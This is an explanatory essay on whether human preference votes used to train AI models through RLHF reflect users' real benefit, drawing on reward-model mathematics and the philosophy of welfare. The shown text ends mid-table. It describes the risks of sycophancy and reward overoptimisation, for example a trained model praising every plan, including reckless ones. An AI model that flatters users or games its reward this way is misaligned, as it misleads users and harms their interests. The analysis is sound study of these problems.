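# Human preference data as a proxy for human benefit

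## What preference data is and what it is taken to show

Preference data is a record of how people chose between, ranked or rated an AI model's answers. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. This gives a model knowledge and fluency but does not make it a good assistant, so developers then adjust its behaviour in a second stage called post-training. Human judgements of which answer is better have long been a main input to post-training. The best-known method for using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people tended to choose.

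Developers turned to such judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy signal. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. People also find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so a rater (anyone whose judgement enters the data) can help train a model on tasks the rater could not do well alone.

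A separate question is whether raters' choices reflect benefit, meaning what makes a person's life go better for that person. The answer depends on how the choices come about and how developers use them.

### From a choice to a score

For example, a user might tell an assistant that they plan to quit a salaried job and sell handmade furniture. Answer A praises the plan and the user's courage. Answer B compares the cost of workshop rent and timber with the likely sales, and shows that the business would lose money. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads the user's message (the prompt) and both answers, then picks one.

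A developer could instead ask raters to score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner. An early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. But before training, the developers discarded the strength of each preference and kept only which answer the rater preferred.

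"Chosen" means only that someone preferred an answer to the alternative shown. Lambert points out that both answers can be wrong and the model can still learn from the pair. A third answer that praised the user's craft and then worked through the numbers might have beaten both.

To turn votes into numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

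P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Suppose 100 raters compare the furniture answers and 73 choose A. The score difference that fits this result is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.99. A difference of 2 would mean about 88 votes in 100, and a difference of 3 about 95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good.

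*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this model to people's choices between short video clips of a system's behaviour. Raters could also call two clips equally good. If they said they could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out. The paper likens the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. On the usual Elo scale, answer A would be about 174 points ahead of answer B.

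The gap in score between responses A and B reflects how reliably raters pick A, and doesn't measure how much better A is for anyone. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the gap is the same whether they found A slightly warmer or found B unbearable. The 27 votes for B also count the same whether those raters foresaw that A would lose the user their savings or disliked its punctuation.

Nobody can collect votes on every answer that a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It is usually a language model altered to read a prompt and an answer and output a single score, r. For each comparison, training reduces the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. The average loss over all 100 votes is smallest when the gap is about 1,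 so training makes the gap reflect the vote shares. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can also score answers that no human has rated.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models' accuracy in predicting raters' choices usually peaked at 60 to 75 per cent at the time, on comparisons outside the training set. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters. If 73 of 100 raters choose response A, a reward model that always predicts A will still be wrong 27 times.

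### From a score to a trained model

In RLHF the reward model takes the raters' place. The assistant model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The loop runs over a great many prompts and needs no human while it runs. Without a brake it would push the model towards whatever text happened to score highest, including text quite unlike anything the raters had seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

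r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models are equally likely to give the answer, the penalty is zero. If the model in training is ten times as likely to give it, the penalty is 2.3β, and the answer needs a higher score to offset that. Overoptimisation means maximising a proxy past the point where the quantity it stands for starts to fall. The penalty limits this but does not rule it out. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

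In the usual set-up, as Lambert and Calandra describe it, the model takes no further action on a prompt after answering, and the reward model scores the finished text. Whether the user then quits the job and how the furniture sells can affect training only to the extent that a rater foresaw it.

### Who the raters are and what they can know

According to Lambert, professional annotators produce the preference data for the most popular models. Developers hire them through data vendors and give them detailed instructions on what to reward. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and can run for six weeks, and the buyer often throws out much of the first batches. An annotator with enough time can redo the arithmetic in answer B or look up the price of oak. But the furniture plan is usually someone else's, so the annotator does not know how much the user has saved, whether a partner's salary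 would cover the rent or how miserable the job is, and will never hear what the user decided. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert treats it as an open question whether judgements made as paid work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

Some annotators also write the prompts, which brings them closer to a user's position. Lambert relays a question prompted by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is that they will favor sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts or merits do not justify. Someone who has just written out a plan may like to hear it praised, even if they wrote it only as an exercise.

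Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button know their own circumstances far better than any annotator. The person with the furniture plan knows the bank balance and something about the local market. But that person doesn't yet know the outcome, since people usually rate a response within minutes and the business would take months to succeed or fail. Users who click are also a self-selected group. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and cautioned that such data differs from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic conversations. The ratings in their data applied to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up does not show which answer earned it. Other products occasionally show a user two answers side by side and ask for a choice. Some companies train on those choices, while others only use them to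 compare models.

Leaderboard voters use a public website such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where they type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks models by these votes. A visitor may have a real question, and then has the same knowledge and the same gaps in it as any other user. But a visitor may equally have invented a task to test the models, in which case the answers have no consequences to learn about. The votes are still commercially important. Lambert notes that Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within about eight months of launching a paid testing service for companies.

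All these people vote before they can see what effect an answer has. For many requests that does little harm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference training works well when people can judge success immediately, as when an answer follows instructions, explains something clearly or supplies working code. They are concerned about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves the user best. Platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem. Finding out would take more time and money than collecting a vote, and the results would be harder to turn into the large amount of data that training needs.

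### How developers use preference data in 2026

Human votes are now one of several training signals. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model compares answers against written principles, and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Sharma and colleagues report that human feedback is still central to post-training, alongside model-written data based on specifications or constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

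The companies' limited disclosures are consistent with this account. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, workers engaged through data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", and post-training aims for behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the post-training material and also mentions reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data, but has no separate entry for preference votes. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b*, the company's page for one of its language models, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and code,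 where a program can often check the result, and on multi-turn conversation, where checking is much harder.

None of these documents gives proportions. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outsiders can therefore only guess how much human votes shape a particular assistant. For the furniture question, preferences of some kind, human or AI, probably matter a lot, because no program can mark advice about quitting a job as right or wrong.

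### What must hold for a vote to indicate benefit

Suppose again that 73 of 100 raters choose answer A. This result shows that A is better for the user, and that a model trained on such votes will serve similar users well, only if all of the following assumptions hold.

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail for the furniture plan |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to preference | What is good for the user is what the user prefers | The user wants the business and would be worse off with it |
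| Lasting to momentary preference | What the user favours now is what the user will favour later, knowing more | The user enjoys the praise tonight and regrets it when the savings run out |
| Preference to judgement | The rater can tell which answer meets the preference | The rater does not notice that A leaves out the costs |
| Judgement to score | The reward model's number represents the raters' judgements | The number merges raters who liked A's tone with raters who thought the plan sound |
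| Score to behaviour | A model that scores highly behaves as the raters wanted | The trained model praises every plan, including ones the raters would have called reckless |

Philosophers disagree about the link from benefit to preference. Some theories of welfare define benefit as getting what one prefers, and on those theories the link always holds. The later links depend more on psychology and engineering. Lambert and Calandra stress that the reward model, the trained model and the tests that developers use to evaluate it are separate parts that can diverge. They say that engineers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, and that nobody has proved this.

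Failures can also cancel out, so that a rater picks the more helpful response for a reason unrelated to its helpfulness. For example, a rater might correctly choose B because it contains a neat table of figures, without checking any of them. The same rater would choose the table even if the figures were wrong. Votes that match benefit in one set of cases are therefore weak evidence that votes will match it in another, unless we know something about why the raters voted as they did.

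How much a broken link matters depends on what a developer uses the votes for. A developer may treat satisfying people's preferences as the goal. An assistant that gives people the answers they prefer then succeeds by definition, and the remaining problems are in measurement, such as having too few raters or a reward model that predicts their preferences badly. If most users with such plans prefer A, then A is the better answer, even if the furniture business later fails.

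The other use of preference data is as evidence of something else, such as accuracy or the user's benefit. People tend to prefer code that works, so their votes on programming answers are evidence of which code works, though a developer who can run the code needs the votes much less. Anthropic's stated aim of matching a constitution suggests that it uses workers' choices at least partly as evidence. A developer who treated the furniture votes as evidence of benefit would want to know how users fared after reading each answer, and would give the votes less weight if those who read A fared worse.

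The mathematics is the same whether the developer wants to find out what people like or what helps them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* treats the score as a hidden factor that explains the rater's judgements, which leaves open what those judgements are evidence of. A reward model fitted to the 73 votes will favour A in either case.

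## Whether getting what you prefer is good for you

Votes can indicate benefit only if what people prefer is connected to what is good for them. Philosophers who study well-being (or welfare) disagree about how the two are connected. They ask what is good for a person in itself, and set aside things such as money that are good only for what they bring. They also distinguish what is good for a person from what is morally good, since donating to charity may be right and still leave the donor worse off.

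The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Each implies a different interpretation of the 73 votes for answer A, which praised the user's plan to quit a job and sell furniture.

### Three theories of benefit

Hedonists hold that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. Praise is pleasant, so on this view answer A does the user some good as soon as they read it. A hedonist would subtract the months of worry about money that might follow. The votes matter only as evidence of how the user will feel, and a developer could get better evidence by asking the user from time to time how they feel.

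The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine. The machine could give you the experience of writing a great novel, or of anything else you value, for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you were on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. If so, how a life feels from the inside cannot be all that matters. An assistant that tells every aspiring novelist that their manuscript is brilliant does something similar on a smaller scale, because it offers the feeling of having written a great novel whether or not they have. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism because of this one case. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue achievements for their own sake, so even a distrust of fake achievement may be a habit that brings more pleasure.

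Preference-satisfaction theory, which many philosophers call the desire theory, holds that a person's benefit consists in getting what the person prefers. A preference is satisfied when the preferred thing actually happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. A desire to write a great novel is satisfied only if the person writes one, not if a machine gives them the experience of writing one. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) traces the theory's rise among economists. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, and used people's desires, measured in money, as an indirect measure of them. Later economists such as John Harsanyi dropped the states of consciousness and treated a person's own preferences as the final test of what is good for that person, rather than as evidence of it.

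Preference data seems to fit best with the theory that getting what you prefer is good for you, though even here the fit is imperfect. The theory concerns people's preferences about their own lives, whereas a vote records which of two texts someone preferred, and that person is often not the user. Most defenders of the theory also count only what people want for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels the trip, it snows anyway, and the snow does her no good. Similarly, most people want business advice only because they want the business to succeed. If someone prefers advice that praises their plan for a furniture business, and the business fails, getting that advice did not benefit them, except to the extent that they wanted praise for its own sake.

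According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, commonly including knowledge, friendship and health. A developer who accepted such a list would judge answers by their effect on the user's knowledge, health and so on, and would use votes mainly to learn what people enjoy. Critics find these theories elitist. Some philosophers therefore hold a mixed view, that the listed goods benefit a person only if the person also wants or enjoys them. Others put autonomy on the list, which gives a developer some reason to respect even poor choices. Believing that a choice is bad for someone also doesn't commit anyone to interfering with it.

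In most ordinary cases the three theories agree. A user who loses their savings will probably have less pleasure, more frustrated desires and less security. Heathwood points out that nearly everyone wants knowledge and friendship, so a desire theorist and a list theorist will usually recommend the same things and disagree only about why they are good. Readers can therefore judge much of the evidence about preference data without choosing a theory. The choice matters when a person gets what they prefer and still seems no better off.

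### Cases where a satisfied preference seems to be no benefit

The main attraction of preference-satisfaction theory is an idea that Peter Railton put forward in 1986, that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware of it. It is hard to believe that we can benefit people by giving them things that will never appeal to them. The objections to the theory are mostly counterexamples, and each one also affects how to interpret a vote in preference data.

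Some preferences rest on false beliefs. Heathwood imagines a person who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have recently developed a severe cherry allergy. Eating the pie satisfies the desire and makes the person ill. Many philosophers conclude that satisfying a desire is good for someone only if the desire is informed. Heathwood argues that this restriction is unnecessary and counts all of a person's actual desires, including mistaken ones. On this view, eating the pie is good for the person in itself but bad for them overall, because the illness frustrates many of their other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick or to go on a hike.

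This reply seems to me to work as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on votes.

The pie is bad overall only because the theory counts every desire the person has or will have, whereas a vote records just one of them. If a user enjoyed answer A and then lost their savings, one desire was satisfied and many were frustrated, but a thumbs-up that night would have recorded only the satisfied one.

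Other preferences concern things too remote to affect the person who has them. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but you never meet again or hear of it. According to the simplest desire theory, this recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible.

Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. That rule excludes your desire for the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a devoted fan's desire for the team to win, and a win does seem to benefit the fan. Heathwood considers another rule, which counts a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. This rule counts the fan's desire when the fan knows the team has won, and excludes your desire about the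 stranger because you never learn of the recovery. But it also implies that a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never find out and it never affects anything else you care about. Some philosophers instead say that the recovery in Parfit's case does benefit you.

A paid annotator, who never hears how the furniture business went, is in much the same position as the person in Parfit's example. Nobody collects votes to find out what makes annotators' lives go better, so an annotator's preference matters only as a guide to what benefits someone else.

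People also prefer things for other people's sake, or out of duty. Amartya Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you would act to stop it even if it did not affect your own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences draws a dilemma from Sen's work. If "preference" covers everything that shapes people's choices, including concern for others, views on justice and moral commitments, it explains those choices well but is a poor measure of the chooser's welfare. If it covers only self-regarding wishes, it is closer to welfare but no longer explains what people choose.

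Overvold argued that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. A sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's interest. But a voluntary act is what the person most wants to do, and if it is also informed, a simple desire theory implies that it is in their interest. Heathwood replies that a desire theory can define a person's interest by the total satisfaction of their desires over a whole life. Suppose a woman turns down a post abroad to nurse her father. Nursing him satisfies one desire of strength 10, and the post would have satisfied four desires of strength 3 over the following years. She does what she most wants but ends up with a total of 10 instead of 12, so her act can count as a sacrifice.

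Preference data can be more useful when annotators act from duty. An annotator may enjoy answer A more but choose B because they were told to reward accuracy. Although that vote is a poor guide to what the annotator likes, it may be a better guide to what helps the user than a vote for A would be.

The objection about adaptation is harder to answer. People sometimes stop wanting what they can't get. Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people raised in better circumstances. Martha Nussbaum uses such cases to argue for judging lives by what people are able to do and be. Heathwood concedes that a person who has adapted this way gets everything they want, that their situation still seems unfortunate, and that the desire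 theory may be unable to explain why.

Not all adaptation is bad. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching has adapted, and few people would call the new preference defective. But satisfied preferences look the same in the pianist as in someone who has learned to expect very little. High ratings can likewise reflect low expectations. A user who has never been able to afford a lawyer may give top marks to a vague answer about an eviction notice because it is more help than they have ever had, while a user with a lawyer in the family might mark the same answer down.

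In Parfit's other well-known case, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug that gives no pleasure but is always available for free. A theory that just adds up satisfied desires implies that becoming addicted would make your life better, since you would satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit concluded that the theory should instead consider people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. But some people have no such preferences, and it isn't clear that a preference about a whole life should always override a narrower one. Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, not things the person is merely disposed to go after. Clicks and return visits show what people go after, and a developer who counted them as satisfied preferences would, by the same reasoning, count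 the addiction as a large benefit.

The theory also needs a rule for which preferences count when they change over time. In Heathwood's example, a person wants for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday but has come to dread it by the time the day arrives. It seems best for them not to jump, however long they held the earlier desire. But if they would spend years regretting that decision, perhaps they should jump.

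### What a fully informed self would want

The usual fix is to replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew more and reasoned better. Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this idea, and John Rawls developed it in 1971. A fully informed person would not want the cherry pie. The fix also handles the case of a young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay. He could work outside as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what either life would be like, so his choice tells us little about which life would be best for him.

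Giving people what their informed selves would want can fail to benefit them as they are now. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he had educated his palate, but that giving him caviar now would not benefit him. Railton avoids this problem by asking what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are, with your present tastes and limits. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory. Griffin's advisor could love caviar and still recommend something else for him. In the furniture case, an advisor who knew how the business would turn out might want the user to read answer B, or might want the same figures presented with more encouragement because the user would otherwise stop reading.

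David Sobel and Connie Rosati both object to the idea of a fully informed self. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes Sobel's conclusion that the hope of building a fully informed vantage point is misguided. Suppose a monk who has never lived outside his monastery wants to compare his life with a cook's and a gardener's. To know what those lives are like, he would have to live them, but then he could no longer know what it is like to be a monk who has never lived outside. Knowing one of these lives from the inside gets in the way of knowing another, so nobody can simply add up the experiences and compare them.

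Rosati objects that the fully informed person may be so different from you that you would not recognise their judgements as authoritative. Heathwood adds that an ideal advisor might feel only contempt for your ignorance and wish you ill. Stipulating that the advisor wants what is good for you would make the theory circular, because it would define your good as whatever someone who wants your good would want for you.

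Full information may also fail to change a preference. Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Others think she is wasting her life, so they must be judging it by something other than her informed preferences. Adapted preferences can also survive full information, because learning about better lives may not make a person want one.

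Fumagalli defends a more modest version, which requires accurate information about the options and reasonably consistent preferences, but not complete knowledge or unlimited powers of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises behavioural economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing errors from their choices. It argues that these economists assume every person contains a rational agent with stable preferences, and that this model is psychologically and philosophically problematic. Fumagalli replies that economists can identify informed preferences without assuming an inner agent, and cites a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel as an example. They treat one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's choice changes with the setting, the method does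 not rank the options, unless one of the choices came from a demonstrable mistake about them.

Suppose a rater picks answer A when reading on a phone and answer B when reading at a desk. Bernheim and Rangel's method can't rank the answers from these two votes alone. If the rater misread A on the phone and thought it included the workshop rent, the developer can discard that vote and keep the one for B. This is far more practical than consulting an ideal advisor, but the developer has to collect repeated choices and check what raters understood, because a single vote doesn't provide that information.

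### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2011) that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking into account everything the person cares about. If we instead defined it as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, people would by definition prefer what they believe is good for them, and the preference-satisfaction theory would be uninformative about welfare.

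Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, return to something like Pigou's position as an alternative. They treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. An economist can use this evidence without first deciding what welfare is. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, says a choice is evidence of well-being when the person has true beliefs about the available options, is a competent judge of what is good for them, and is aiming at their own well-being.

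Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. A person who knows that the drink is deadly, can see that dying would be bad for them and is trying to do what is best for them won't drink it. Someone who doesn't know what arsenic is may drink it, and so may someone whose fragile emotional state leads them to misjudge whether death would be bad for them. Someone else may drink it knowingly, to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. People can also knowingly choose what is worse for them out of weakness of will, as when a smoker knows that quitting would be better but carries on smoking.

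Hausman's account is about people who choose for themselves. Annotators choose on behalf of others, so the conditions need a small change before they can serve as a test of preference data. A vote is good evidence that an answer benefits the user to the extent that:

1. The rater has true beliefs about the answers, including whether what they state is correct and what would probably happen if the user acted on them.
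2. The rater is a competent judge of what is good for this user.
3. The rater is choosing for the sake of the user's benefit, and not because an answer is more enjoyable to read, quicker to approve or closer to the rater's own opinions.

All three conditions are matters of degree, and the same rater can meet them for one request and fail them for another. A user who asks for a soup recipe and cooks it before voting meets all three well enough. The user with the furniture plan knows their own life, which helps with the second condition, but doesn't know whether the sales forecast is realistic. Like the smoker, that user may also fail the third condition, by seeing that answer B is more useful but voting for A because it was nicer to read. An annotator with a spreadsheet may do better on the first condition and worse on the second.

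To apply the test, a developer needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, which people accept whatever their theory of welfare. Hersch suggests that the platitudes are most useful for calibration. An economist can check people's choices in cases that the platitudes settle, then trust their choices in similar cases that the platitudes don't settle. A developer could do the same by checking whether raters reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. But obvious cases may differ from hard ones in ways that affect raters' judgment, so raters who spot a deadly dose may still fail to notice that a business plan is bad.

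Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts that preferences may be fallible evidence of well-being, but argues that Hausman and McPherson must show that preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Hersch objects that Hausman and McPherson's account justifies other measures equally well. Surveys of life satisfaction are also evidence of well-being under suitable conditions, and if a survey and people's choices support different policies, a government can't use the account to decide which to follow.

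Hersch's objection also applies to preference data whenever votes favour one answer and a later survey of users favours the other. The conditions can settle some of these conflicts. A user who answers a survey six months after quitting the job knows how the furniture sold, so the survey meets the first condition better than a vote on the night. But if both measures met the conditions equally well, the disagreement would remain. Hausman has since become more doubtful about deferring to people's choices. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), he writes that the findings of behavioural economics undermine the practice of relying on individuals' preferences to determine what makes them better off.

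### The same dispute in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They had often used words such as "intentions", "desires" and "values" as if they meant much the same thing, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets for alignment. To see how they differ, suppose the user with the furniture plan asks an assistant to write a resignation letter.

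| Target | What the assistant does, on Gabriel's definition | With the resignation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Writes a letter of resignation, however badly worded the request |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | Writes a polite letter that gives proper notice |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Adds warm praise, because the user has always responded well to it |
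| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Points out the likely losses first, if the user would want to know |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for the user, objectively speaking | Tries to protect the user's income and health |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Also considers the user's family and the user's right to decide |

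Gabriel accepts that revealed preferences have practical advantages, since the data is available and economists have studied it thoroughly. But people prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt to deprivation. A system that learned from such preferences could also absorb entrenched discrimination. Informed preferences correct some errors but can still be self-destructive or unethical. Gabriel is more favourable to well-being as a target, because people disagree less about its core elements, such as health, security and relationships, than philosophers' disputes suggest. But well-being is still an incomplete target, because stealing may be in a user's interest and an assistant should not help with it. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow principles that combine several of these targets and that people with different moral beliefs could accept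 as fair.

Preference data doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. It is closest to revealed preferences, but by that Gabriel means what people's behaviour shows about how they want to live, whereas a vote is a stated opinion about a piece of text. Developers who write detailed instructions for annotators also try to bring in some of the later rows by asking for votes that reflect accuracy or safety.

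*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the whole approach, which it calls preferentism. It describes preferentism as four ideas: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. RLHF depends on several of these ideas, because it represents preferences as a score and trains a model to increase that score.

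Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. "Preference" is a thin concept that means only that one option ranks above another, whereas concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health also describe what is good about an option. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. A vote records only the decision, so it doesn't show what a rater would want in a different case. If the next user plans to borrow heavily to open a restaurant, a rater who chose answer A for its kindness might still want a kind answer, while one who chose it because the furniture plan looked sound might want a warning.

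They also argue that some values can't be put on a single scale. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a little money to one should make it the better choice. If the person still can't choose, the options weren't equal, and the person's preferences have a gap.

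A reward model can't represent incomplete preferences, because any two scores are either equal or unequal. Suppose a rater can't decide between the kindness of answer A and the candour of answer B, and correcting a spelling mistake in A doesn't settle it. If the interface requires a choice, the rater will pick one, and training will treat that as a sign that the chosen answer is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, but those experiments did not concern chatbot answers, so they don't show how often this happens to raters.

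The critique applies only to some uses of preference training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They object to using it for an assistant that helps a person with many parts of life over a long time. They would align such an assistant with standards suited to its role instead of with preferences.

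They also point out that annotators usually answer a narrower question than whether a response is good for the user. An annotator may have to judge how well two responses follow the user's instructions, for example. If the user asked for encouragement, answer A follows the instruction better, and an annotator can accurately say so while believing that the user should keep the job.

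## Preferences of the moment and preferences that last

Raters nearly always vote before an answer has had any effect, so preference data consists almost entirely of momentary preferences, meaning what people favour before they know the consequences. A later judgement of the same answer is closer to a considered preference, one that a person holds after reflection, with relevant information or in hindsight.

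People's later judgements differ from their earlier ones partly because they have learned more. A year of sales figures, for example, would change anyone's view of the furniture plan. But the judgements can also conflict when people have learned nothing new.

### Choosing, experiencing and remembering

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things that economists call "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and researchers infer it from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Bentham meant by the word. In the paper's example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock every time it is used. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock, and so doesn't mind which toaster to use. The toasters therefore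 have equal decision utility, but the one that gives shocks has lower experienced utility.

People with normal memories make subtler mistakes of the same kind. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, though less for most of them. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Although the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus an extra half-minute, 22 of the 32 chose it. So did 24 of 37 people in a repeat of the experiment.

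The researchers call this choice a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the water. Most students could say which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing and seem to have picked the trial they remembered as less bad. In this and related studies, people judged a past episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, and gave its length very little weight. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

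Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, in which doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for a random half of them. The extra minute was only mildly uncomfortable, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

If people remember conversations in the same way, a friendly last message could raise the rating of a long and unhelpful exchange. This is a guess, because the experiments used short episodes that people could only endure or watch. The cold-water experiment does show that a later judgement can be the wrong one. Students knew that more time in the water would be worse while they had a hand in it, but got this wrong a few minutes later.

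People also misjudge experiences in advance. According to *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005), people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Someone who imagines making furniture for a living probably thinks about the woodworking and not about sending invoices. They may also overestimate how long they would be miserable if the business failed, so these errors can make a plan look either better or worse than it is.

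Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their analysis only where someone has already decided that experience is the right standard, and they don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. A person who would rather struggle in a workshop than be comfortable in an office isn't making the same mistake as the patient with the toasters.

### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to what happens now compared with everything that happens later. For example, suppose a user counts later effects at half their value. Answer A gives the user pleasant praise, which is worth 6 now and nothing later. Answer B is worth 2 now and 7 later, because it prevents a serious mistake.

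| When the user compares the answers | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week before reading them | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 | B |
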